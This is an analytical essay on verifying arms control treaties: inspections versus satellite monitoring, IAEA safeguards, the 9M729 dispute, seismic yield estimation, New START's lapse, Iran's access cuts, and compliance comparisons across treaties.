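Ten missiles a year were far too few for a full count, but random selection made cheating risky. Suppose one missile in ten carried an undeclared warhead. The chance that ten random checks would find at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. If only one missile in fifty carried an extra warhead, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 0.18, but over five years of inspections it would rise to 0.64. Each random choice gives inspectors a new chance to find a violation, unlike repeated satellite passes over the same roof. Small-scale cheating might still go undetected for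 years, though it would matter less militarily.

New START dropped the monitoring at factory gates. By then Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s, and one American inspector said the work at Votkinsk had become "very monotonous". Critics objected that the United States would lose its own count of new missiles and have to rely on serial numbers that Russia supplied. They also feared that Russia could slip extra missiles into a base after an exercise. American officials replied that they had watched the Russian force closely for 15 years and that hiding missiles at such low production rates would be difficult. This answer seems fair, but it means that fewer checks were enough under New START partly because START had required so many.

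Unlike satellite surveillance, inspections could also be suspended by the state under inspection, at a time when its rival might want them most. According to Baker, START let either side suspend nearly the whole verification system while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis.

In December 2001 the US State Department announced that the parties had met START's final limits. The US government also judged Russia to be complying with New START in every year of inspections, which stopped in 2020. Inspections gave these judgments a firmer basis, especially on warheads, than launcher counts had provided during the Cold War.

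### Why the lists of sites mattered

INF, START and New START did not let inspectors search a country beyond its designated sites. INF inspectors could visit only the sites the treaty designated, and even START's "suspect sites" were listed in its database. START and New START left the search for hidden missiles to satellites and other intelligence.

But the lists made satellites more useful. Once a state had declared where its missiles were, an analyst who saw one anywhere else had grounds for suspicion without needing to know its exact type or purpose. A declaration also forces a dishonest state to tell more detailed lies. In Baker's example, a state reports how many missiles it keeps at each base, so a visit to one base could prove the report false. If the state gave only a national total, inspectors would need to know about many more bases to catch the lie.

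### The 9M729 missile

Baker found only one allegation of a serious, secret violation of the INF Treaty, START or New START. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile that the INF Treaty prohibited. It later identified the missile as the 9M729.

In a November 2018 briefing to reporters, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Coats described how Russia had disguised its tests of the 9M729 missile. The treaty allowed a state to test sea- and air-launched missiles of any range from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first fired the 9M729 from such a launcher to well over 500 kilometers, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometers. Each test looked legal on its own, so to detect the violation, analysts had to recognize that both used the same missile.

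The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* cites reports that American concerns dated from 2008. The Obama administration began telling members of Congress about them in late 2011 and raised them with Russia in May 2013. Coats dates the start of development to the mid-2000s and the first tests to the end of that decade, so the United States took perhaps eight years from the start of development to make an accusation. Baker puts that delay at about five years, which is closer to the time between the first tests and the complaint. The time detection took is harder to determine, because analysts suspected something long before they were ready to call it a violation.

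The United States has not published its evidence. Coats said that Russia kept demanding more information to learn how the Americans had detected the missile. Washington did give Moscow the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and the internal name of the launcher vehicle. The coordinates suggest remote sensors, while the names could have come from intercepted messages or human sources. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring, especially NTM, worked adequately.

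Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in May 2001, before Russia is thought to have begun developing the 9M729 missile, so inspectors had no chance to find it. More years of inspection might not have helped much, because the gate monitors had been at Votkinsk, a ballistic missile plant, whereas the Novator design bureau developed the 9M729 alongside similar missiles that were legal.

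Inspectors also can't determine a cruise missile's range by measuring its dimensions. The treaty defined range as the greatest distance the missile could fly before running out of fuel, which depends on its weight, altitude and route as well as its fuel. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the disputed missile if the United States would demonstrate that its missile-defense launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The American negotiator, Andrea Thompson, replied that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile would fly. A close study of the engine and fuel tank might have narrowed the estimate, but when Russia held a display that month, it showed foreign military attachés only the missile's canister.

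Russia insisted that the 9M729 had flown less than 480 kilometers at its maximum range. By December 2016 it had apparently begun deploying the missile, and two meetings of the treaty's compliance commission, in 2016 and 2017, achieved nothing. The United States withdrew in August 2019, and President Trump cited as another reason the growing missile forces of China, which had never joined the treaty. According to Baker, American officials believed that Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles by then, a small force compared with the one the treaty had eliminated.

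Later evidence from Ukraine supports the American charge. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) quotes a senior Ukrainian official as saying that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025. A military source said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers. Reuters also examined pictures of fragments marked "9M729" from a village more than 600 kilometers from Russian territory. It seems more likely that the American charge was right than that Russia extended the missile's range after the treaty lapsed.

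Detection came early enough to prevent a large surprise, but it did not correct the violations. The Soviet Union eventually gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar because it wanted further agreements with the United States, while Russia kept the 9M729 and let the INF Treaty end.

### Accounting for nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes five nuclear powers and obliges its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. Those members must accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. Safeguards focus on uranium and plutonium, because obtaining material pure enough for a bomb is the hardest part of making one.

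Safeguards work like a financial audit. The state declares its nuclear plants, and each plant keeps accounts of its material. If a store starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30, it should finish with 90. Inspectors measure what is there and ask about any gap too large to be a measurement error. The agency tries to detect the loss of enough material for one weapon, which it defines as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Some critics think a bomb could need only an eighth to a half as much.

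Inspectors make these checks every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. Between visits, tamper-evident seals and cameras show whether anyone has had access to stored material. If nobody has, the inspectors don't need to count it again.

Inspectors can't measure everything precisely. A thief could take a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many. Inspectors guard against the first by weighing many containers roughly, and against the second by testing a random sample with sensitive instruments. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA has chosen a detection probability of 90 to 95 percent.

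A much higher probability of detection would require testing many more containers. Suppose a state has removed a little plutonium from 10 percent of the containers in a large store, and that the test never misses a tampered container. A sample of *n* containers has a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of including at least one tampered container. Inspectors would need to test 22 containers to reach 90 percent, 29 to reach 95 percent and 44 to reach 99 percent.

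Baker found no case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert enough material for a weapon from a plant under these safeguards. A few states, including South Korea and Yugoslavia, reportedly diverted tiny amounts. This record is impressive, but a state that expects inspectors to catch it at a declared plant may build a secret one instead.

### Iraq before 1991

Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under ordinary safeguards, and the safeguards did not reveal them. The 90–95 percent detection target applied only to material at declared sites, not to plants that the state had never reported.

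Iraq's program was the most alarming. Iraq did some of the secret work in buildings next to declared facilities that IAEA inspectors were visiting. The program became known only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also planned to seize uranium from a safeguarded reactor, but coalition bombing destroyed equipment it needed to turn the uranium into a weapon.

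The negotiators who designed the safeguards around 1970 did not expect the IAEA to find hidden plants. Baker's sources suggest that they thought most states could not build a complete nuclear fuel industry on their own, and that national intelligence agencies would discover and report any secret facility. They also doubted that states would accept wide-ranging searches or that the IAEA had a good way to carry them out. Iraq proved them wrong about both the difficulty of building secret plants and the ability of intelligence agencies to find them, so its program was a failure for remote monitoring as well as for inspection.

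Under the old agreements, the IAEA could request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but in practice governments thought this appropriate only when there was already credible evidence of a violation. The agency did not begin using satellite images until the 1990s. It never requested a special inspection of the suspected reactor site in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

Ordinary safeguards occasionally uncovered more than their designers intended. Soon after North Korea accepted safeguards, inspectors found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea had invited them to examine the activity it was misreporting, an opportunity they never had in Iraq.

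### The Additional Protocol

The discovery of Iraq's nuclear program changed the safeguards system. Rafael Grossi, who later became head of the IAEA, wrote that "what Chernobyl was to safety, Iraq was to safeguards". The agency began by using powers it already had, such as swabbing surfaces at nuclear sites for traces of uranium or plutonium. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a model for new agreements that states could sign in addition to their existing ones.

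A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must declare much more than under a safeguards agreement alone, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges and some nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. If inspectors then find a centrifuge workshop that the state failed to declare, the omission is harder to excuse and gives them strong grounds to suspect a hidden enrichment plant.

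The protocol also lets inspectors ask to visit almost any location in the country, usually with 24 hours' notice. At a location the state has not declared, they must first take environmental samples, and they can go further only if the results don't resolve the question. If the state says it cannot provide access, it must try to satisfy the IAEA another way, such as at a neighboring location. This is a much broader right than inspectors had under the INF Treaty or START.

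More than half of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members without nuclear weapons have adopted the protocol, but many have not. Baker counts it among the strongest verification systems and notes that these have had no known major failures. That record is short and contains few real tests. No state is known to have tried to build or run a secret plant for producing nuclear material while under the protocol. The protocol may have deterred some states, but the states most interested in a secret program also had the most reason not to sign it.

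Iran is the closest case to a test of whether inspectors can detect undeclared nuclear activity. While Iran was applying the Additional Protocol, which it stopped doing in 2021, IAEA inspectors took samples at three suspected sites and found processed uranium at all of them. Iran struggled to explain the traces. The inspectors detected undeclared activity, but it isn't clear how long after it took place, and Iran's limited cooperation kept them from learning its purpose.

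Even in cooperative countries, ruling out hidden activity can take years. At the end of 2021, the IAEA was still working on that question for 60 of the 132 states with both a safeguards agreement and the protocol in force. An unfinished evaluation does not imply that the IAEA suspected a state of cheating, because proving the absence of a secret site takes far longer than checking a declared one.

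### Intelligence tips and credible findings

To use its right of access, the IAEA must know where to look. Baker identified four states where the IAEA had investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations began mainly or entirely because of tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the IAEA was using exceptional powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the war. The agency's ordinary procedures did not provide the main lead in any of the four states.

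Four cases are a small sample, and almost all of them involved states that were not under the Additional Protocol. But the explanation is plausible, since governments have spies and better satellites, intercept messages, and can watch international trade in suspicious equipment. No treaty obliges them to tell the IAEA what they know, however. Inspection of undeclared sites has therefore depended on remote monitoring and espionage, even though inspection is usually considered the stronger method.

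Inspectors can produce evidence that other governments will believe, which intelligence agencies find difficult. An accused state can dismiss a foreign intelligence report as a forgery more easily than it can dismiss uranium particles that inspectors collected with its permission and sent to a laboratory. A visit may also clear a state of suspicion.

The right to question a government has sometimes been almost as useful to inspectors as the right to enter a site. After Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria, the IAEA asked why Syria had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral. Syria said the barite was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the IAEA found shipping documents that gave the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the bombing. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor.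 The finding was credible, but it came four years after the bombing, when Syria was sliding into civil war.

### Declared and undeclared chemical weapons

Inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has worked about as well for declared weapons as it did for INF missiles. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in July 2023.

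Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten military action. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international mission had removed the declared stock from the country by mid-2014. OPCW staff soon found gaps in the declaration, which Syria amended repeatedly without resolving them. In 2020 the organization's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, nearly three years after the declared stock was removed.

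The inspectors had confirmed the removal of what Syria declared. They had good reason to doubt that the declaration was complete, but only attacks on people showed that Syria could still use sarin. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 other locations might have been involved in chemical weapons work.

In the convention's first 25 years, no member used its right to demand a challenge inspection, even against Syria.

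## The same limits with and without inspectors

The effect of inspectors is easiest to see when the parties and the limit stay the same and only the monitoring changes. Three cases come close to this. A US-Soviet limit on the size of underground nuclear tests gained inspectors in 1990, New START lost them in 2020, and Iran has given inspectors less and less access since 2021. Comparing SALT I with the INF Treaty doesn't reveal much about what inspectors add, because they differed in many other ways. SALT I limited silos that satellites could count, while the INF Treaty banned missiles small enough to drive around on trucks. Negotiators also tended to ask for inspectors where cheating looked easy.

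Governments don't add or remove inspectors at random, so the effect of inspectors is hard to isolate in these cases. The Soviet Union accepted them while its relations with the United States were improving, and Russia refused them during its war in Ukraine, so any change in compliance might have come from those political conditions. A state that bars inspectors may also appear more compliant than it is, because fewer of its violations are detected, or less compliant, because nobody can clear it of suspicion.

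### Estimating the size of an explosion

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments observed the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until September 1990. The main account of the dispute that followed is *The Politics of Verification* (1993), by Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine. Both men favored a complete test ban, and their employers had both installed seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so they were not neutral.

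The limit was not very demanding. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon first proposed 100, but the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Both sides also had almost two years after signing to test larger warheads before the limit applied. The Soviet Union may therefore have had little to gain from breaking it.

Seismic stations around the world easily detect an explosion of 150 kilotons. Measuring its size is harder. Analysts first work out its magnitude from the height of the primary waves, the fast pressure waves that reach distant stations first. They then convert this to a yield with a formula of the form

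*m* = *A* + *B* log₁₀ *Y* + bias correction,

where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons. The constants *A* and *B* come from past explosions of known yield. The United States had derived its formula from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

The rock beneath Nevada is unusually hot at depth and absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The rock beneath the Soviet test sites absorbs less, so a bomb in Kazakhstan produced a stronger signal than the same bomb in Nevada. American scientists had known since the 1960s that such differences could distort yield estimates. In 1965 the United States set off Longshot, an 80-kiloton explosion, on an Alaskan island where the rock also transmits waves well, and the formula used for Nevada tests gave its yield as 300 kilotons. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, a study of the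 larger Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982, confirmed a large bias between the American and Soviet sites, and Evernden and Marsh (1987) attributed it to the same differences in geology.

Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in the correction causes a large error in the estimated yield. The US government kept its own constants secret, but the formula given earlier for hard rock at the Kazakh site has a slope *B* of 0.75. With that slope, an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimate by a factor of 10^(0.1/0.75), or about 1.36, so a legal test of 150 kilotons can look like one of 204.

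Suppose the true bias is 0.35. Without correction, the same 150-kiloton test appears to be 150 × 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 440 kilotons. Correcting for half the bias leaves an error of 0.175 and an estimate of about 257 kilotons, while correcting for all of it gives 150.

### Charges of "likely" violation

The United States used about half the right correction. After the 150-kiloton limit took effect, the Air Force office that ran the seismic network reported Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction. But the panel wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, so it recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested. The smaller correction made analysts less likely to miss a violation but more likely to raise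 false alarms about tests near the limit.

Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the repeated American charges in the 1980s that the Soviet Union had "likely" violated the treaty. With the best estimate of the bias, a few Soviet tests still had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, but no more than random error would produce if every test had been legal. The treaty's supporting documents also excused one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, because designers can't predict a weapon's yield exactly.

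Some officials also misdescribed the random error. American seismologists said their estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. That was possible but very unlikely, because a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and the same chance of measuring above 600. If the errors were independent, the chance of two such tests both passing as legal was less than 1 in 1,600, too low for a Soviet planner to rely on.

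In June 1988 the director of the arms control agency repeated the charge. Asked to explain it, he said the United States called Soviet violations likely because it could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He was treating a weakness in American measurement as evidence of Soviet cheating.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

President Reagan wanted to renegotiate the treaty around an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten meters from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how fast the cable shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so technicians can estimate the yield from that rate.

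The administration expected this method to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, or about 30 percent, in familiar rock. It was less direct than its supporters implied, because it too depended on the rock and the equipment's position. At a depth of about 700 meters, a one-meter error in the distance between the bomb and the cable could change the yield estimate by 50 kilotons.

In August and September 1988 the two countries tried the method in the Joint Verification Experiment. Each set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site, first in Nevada and then in Kazakhstan, with scientists from the other side present, to compare on-site and seismic measurements of the same explosions. According to press reports, CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140, which the Soviet news agency TASS said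 was the planned yield. TASS reported that the Americans' preferred instrument had detected an American "violation". The State Department said the test was legal, and a 30 percent measurement error could easily account for the excess.

The result from Kazakhstan would have been more informative about the American charges, but Washington refused to publish it. According to van der Vink and Paine, Moscow had agreed to its release. Other Soviet figures partly filled the gap in 1989, when a Soviet journal printed the yields of many past tests. For four of these tests, a station in Norway had recorded Lg waves, which travel through the earth's crust, and all four measurements fell within 30 percent of the published yields. Ringdal (1989) also found that Norwegian recordings could give very accurate yields, and that the bias differed even between two parts of the same Soviet test site.

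This agreed with the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 report for Congress, which expected on-site measurement to do little better than well-calibrated seismic stations. Reagan officials called the report flawed but gave no technical evidence when the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked for it. A senior Pentagon official who had just left office wrote that some colleagues valued CORRTEX for its limitations. It works only if the testing state helps to install it beforehand, so it is no use against secret tests. Time spent on it also delayed talks on a complete ban.

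### The 1990 protocol

A new protocol gave each side the right to measure on site the yield of tests planned above 50 kilotons, and to send inspectors to examine the rock for tests above 35. It took effect with the treaty in December 1990. The Soviet Union had conducted its last test on October 24, so American inspectors never used these rights on a Soviet weapons test.

The Bush administration had already softened the charges in its February 1990 compliance report, which no longer alleged "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. More recent American complaints concern the treaty's notification requirement. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2024) repeats an earlier assessment that Russia has carried out very small nuclear tests since 1996 without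 giving the required notice.

The original charges were therefore probably false alarms, and routine inspection had no chance to change Soviet behavior. The United States had lacked calibration data. The 1974 treaty called for each side to give the other the yields of two past tests in each geologically distinct area. This exchange needed no inspectors, but the treaty required it only after ratification, so it didn't happen until June 1988. If the Senate had approved the treaty in the 1970s, distant seismic stations might have settled most of the dispute a decade earlier.

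### New START after the inspectors left

New START lost its inspections first and its data exchanges and notifications later, which makes it the most informative of the three cases. In March 2020 the two governments stopped inspections because of the coronavirus pandemic, but kept exchanging data twice a year and notifying each other when weapons moved. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*, a 2023 article published for the American Society of International Law, describes what followed. In August 2022 the United States gave notice of an inspection, and the next day Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, but promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits. The United States then withheld its own data and notifications, and also kept to the limits. From then on,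 each side depended almost entirely on its own intelligence to monitor the other.

| Period the State Department assessed | Monitoring beyond its own sensors | Certified compliance? | Judgment on the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Data and notifications, no inspections | Yes | Russia in compliance |
| 2022 | Data and notifications, no inspections | No | Could not confirm the warhead limit for the whole year; Russia likely under it at year's end |
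| First half of 2023 | Almost none after February | No | No significant activity above the limits |
| 2024 | Almost none | No | "High confidence" of no large-scale breach; a small excess of warheads possible |

The Arms Control Association reports that the State Department based its first finding of noncompliance on Russia's refusal to allow inspections and to reschedule a meeting of the treaty's commission. The department did not find that Russia had too many weapons. It had certified Russia's compliance in early 2022, after almost two years without an inspection, so the loss of inspectors alone had not prevented certification.

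Schneider (2022), a former Pentagon official, objected to that certificate in *Trust Without Verification*. He complained that the department had not explained how it could certify compliance after 28 months without inspections, and suspected that it had simply relied on Russian data. He thought Russia might have secretly added warheads to its mobile and submarine missiles. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) dismissed the department's assessment for 2022 as "little more than wishful thinking". Neither critic shows that Russia added warheads, but both are right about the weakness in the department's assessments, because satellites can't count the warheads inside a closed missile.

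The department's later reports partly support the critics. Russia's last declaration, from September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit of 1,550, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) concluded that Russia was probably close to the limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number at times.

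The same report explains what satellites could not replace. Without the declarations, American analysts had no agreed starting figure and no warhead totals for each base. Without inspections, they lost the chance to check the warhead count on up to ten missiles a year, and Russia had less reason to fear being caught in a false declaration. Without notifications, they had less notice when a missile went into storage or a submarine into long repairs, either of which takes warheads off the count. The department conceded that restoring all of this would still have left some uncertainty about the exact number.

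It remained more confident about launchers than about warheads, and the warhead limit was the only numerical limit it raised a concern about. Launchers are easier to see, but Russia was also much further below the limits on them. In September 2022 Russia had 540 deployed missiles and bombers out of a permitted 700, so analysts could have missed dozens of launchers and still been right that it was complying.

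Uncertainty therefore grew mainly over small violations. In 2023 the department warned that its confidence in Russian compliance would "diminish over time", as Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance* reported. Yet two years after the data stopped, it still had high confidence that there was no large breach, and it judged that Russia's violations did not threaten American security. Some of that confidence probably came from the years with inspectors, when the two sides carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. The department would have started with much less confidence under a treaty that had never had inspectors.

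The comparison ended when New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving neither side with a limit to violate. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the central limits for another year, but President Trump declined. RFE/RL's *New START* reported that, twelve days after the treaty expired, a senior American official said he knew of no informal agreement to keep observing it.

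### Iran's shrinking access

Iran's basic obligation under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to build no nuclear weapons and to declare its nuclear material, has not changed. The 2015 nuclear deal added temporary limits on enrichment and much closer monitoring. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the following year, so only the treaty obligation allows a comparison over time.

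Under the deal, the IAEA used cameras and seals to keep an unbroken record between visits, which it calls continuity of knowledge. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) describes other instruments that work without an inspector present, including one that continuously measures the enrichment of uranium in a plant. The IAEA also monitored Iran's uranium mining.

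In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. For a time the cameras kept recording, but Iran held the footage. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment. The IAEA later concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production of centrifuges and uranium ore concentrate and could not restore it. New cameras could record what a workshop made from then on, but not how many centrifuges it had already made or where they had gone.

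Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, where they found evidence that no satellite could have detected. In January 2023 they discovered that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, without telling them. Samples contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent, close to weapons grade, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60 percent. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations, and the agency later said it had no further questions for the time being.

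This partial access also supported American judgments. The U.S. State Department found that Iran expanded its enrichment and stockpile during 2023 but was not doing the key work needed to produce a testable nuclear device. It said that the IAEA's questions about possible undeclared material remained open.

Access became much worse in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began. That contains roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms the agency uses as its measure for one weapon. In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left. Some later returned to undamaged sites, but in November the agency still had no access to the bombed enrichment plants and could not verify where the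 enriched uranium was.

Before the American strikes, commercial satellite images showed a line of trucks outside Fordow. Afterwards they showed bomb craters, earth piled over tunnel entrances at Isfahan and vehicles moving near the damaged sites. The images could not show what the trucks carried. The uranium was in containers about the size of a diver's air tank, so it could be moved in a few vehicles and hidden in any tunnel.

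It is hard to attribute Iran's conduct to the loss of inspectors, because Iran cut access in response to the same sanctions and attacks that may have made a weapon more attractive. The loss had a clearer effect on what outsiders knew. Analysts who lost access under New START became unsure about a small number of warheads, but in Iran they became unsure about the whole stockpile of highly enriched uranium, because the material is small and portable.

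### Inspection by appointment with a satellite

Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose "cooperative technical means" as a way to recover some of what New START lost. Each state would leave the other's satellites alone and also actively display its weapons to them. The two sides would keep New START's limits and resume exchanging data and notifications, either under a treaty or through an informal arrangement that other nuclear states could join.

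The checks would work roughly as follows:

- **Missiles in silos and submarines.** The inspecting state would choose a launcher and a time, and the host would open the silo door or submarine hatch as a satellite passed over.
- **Bombers and mobile launchers.** Each would carry a painted code that a satellite could read. Radar satellites would watch the bases through cloud and at night, and software would flag changes.
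- **Warheads.** The host would take the nose section off a chosen missile and expose the reentry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads, so that a satellite could count them. Alternatively, the two sides could agree to count a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile.
- **Storage sites.** The host would lay sand or metal chains across access roads, so that radar images could reveal whether trucks had passed.

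Some of this looks feasible with existing satellites. An American spy satellite image that Trump posted in 2019 had a resolution of about 10 centimeters or better, roughly three times as sharp as most high-resolution commercial pictures. Loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, long enough for several satellites to pass over. Commercial images are less reliable for showing what is inside a launcher. In one picture of a submarine with its missile hatches open, Morić and Korda could not tell whether it showed missile canisters or protective seals.

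They acknowledge that a satellite can't distinguish a real warhead from a decoy, that clouds can spoil an appointment, and that a state might put an inflatable dummy in a silo. Other countries' satellites could watch the same display. They expect small-scale cheating to remain possible, but think large-scale cheating would become steadily harder to hide.

The warhead count has a more serious gap. Morić and Korda argue that it would at least set an upper limit on how many warheads a missile carries, since a decoy could only raise the count. But this holds only if nobody removes a warhead before the satellite arrives. New START inspectors could keep the missile's nose section in sight while crews moved it. A satellite can observe it only briefly, and each delay for bad weather gives the host more time to prepare. Choosing the missile at the last moment would reduce this risk but not eliminate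 it.

Morić and Korda also cite New START's last years, taking the State Department's "high confidence" about 2024 as evidence that remote monitoring could detect significant violations without Russian cooperation. But that statement shows only that American analysts believed they would have noticed a large violation. Russia isn't known to have attempted one, so that belief was untested.

The plan would also need substantial cooperation from the state under inspection. Russia stopped sending even routine data in 2023, and a government that can bar inspectors can as easily keep its silo doors shut. Morić and Korda reply that satellite appointments would be politically easier to accept than foreign visitors and would reveal fewer secrets, and that a refusal would be a warning. The first point has some merit, since a camera hundreds of kilometers away reveals less about a base than a team walking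 around it would see. The second is less reassuring, because Russia refused inspections for three years and the United States still could not tell whether Russia had exceeded the warhead limit.

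## Comparing compliance rates across treaties

Treaties rarely gain or lose inspectors while everything else stays the same, so much of the remaining evidence comes from comparing different agreements. The obvious method is to group them by how states checked compliance and count the violations in each group, but there are very few treaties, and they differ in much more than their monitoring.

### Agreements that nobody verified

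The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that formally kept the treaty's texts, was expanding its biological weapons program as the treaty took effect. Its leaders had recently set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other medical products. By the late 1980s the whole program employed perhaps 60,000 people. They worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, and a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had the equipment to make about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year.

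The first strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons program came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. In March 1980, five years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, the United States asked the Soviet Union about the outbreak. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the program. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for medicine, but their hosts still denied that the program existed. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992 and banned it by decree. The US State Department believes that Russia still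 has an offensive program.

This was probably the largest violation of an arms control treaty ever discovered, and it lasted at least 17 years. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) treats the convention as an agreement that states will inevitably violate but that may still be worth having for the norm it sets.

Compliance with other unverified commitments has been much better. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range land-based missile warheads, and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. The two sides signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. The United States finished its withdrawals within about a year. Outside estimates of the Russian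 short-range arsenal fell from well over 10,000 warheads in 1991 to perhaps 2,000 two decades later.

American officials complained in 2004 that Russia had not entirely kept its promises on ground-based weapons. Outsiders can't easily check this because the warheads are small and kept in closed storage. Moscow also had its own reasons to collect these weapons, since the Soviet Union was breaking up and many of them were in republics about to become independent.

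The Moscow Treaty of 2002 was even harder to break. Its limit of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads would have applied on only a single day, and New START replaced the treaty in February 2011, almost two years before that day. Until December 2009, each side also learned a good deal about the other's forces from inspections under START. Baker reports that American intelligence doubted it could verify Russian compliance without START, but expected Russia to comply anyway because a larger arsenal was expensive to maintain.

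An average compliance rate across these three commitments would mean very little. The Biological Weapons Convention is the most informative because it required a state to give up weapons it badly wanted and could hide.

### Counting violations

The table below compares these commitments with the main US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties on missiles and missile defenses. A "major violation" here is a deliberate and lasting breach of a central limit. This definition excludes the late dismantling of launchers in 1976 and the many disputes over covers and definitions.

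| Agreement | Checks | In force | Known major violations | Years in violation | Detection lag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | 1975– | 1 (Soviet program) | At least 17 | 5 years to an official query, 14 to firm evidence | Admitted in 1992; US says work continues |
| 1991 nuclear pledges | None | 1991– | None confirmed | Unclear | – | Thousands of warheads withdrawn |
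| Moscow Treaty | None of its own | 2003–2011 | 0 | 0 | – | Replaced before its limit applied |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Remote | 1972–1977 | 0 | 0 | – | Expired |
| ABM Treaty | Remote | 1972–2002 | 1 (Krasnoyarsk radar) | About 8 | 2 to 2.5 years | Radar dismantled |
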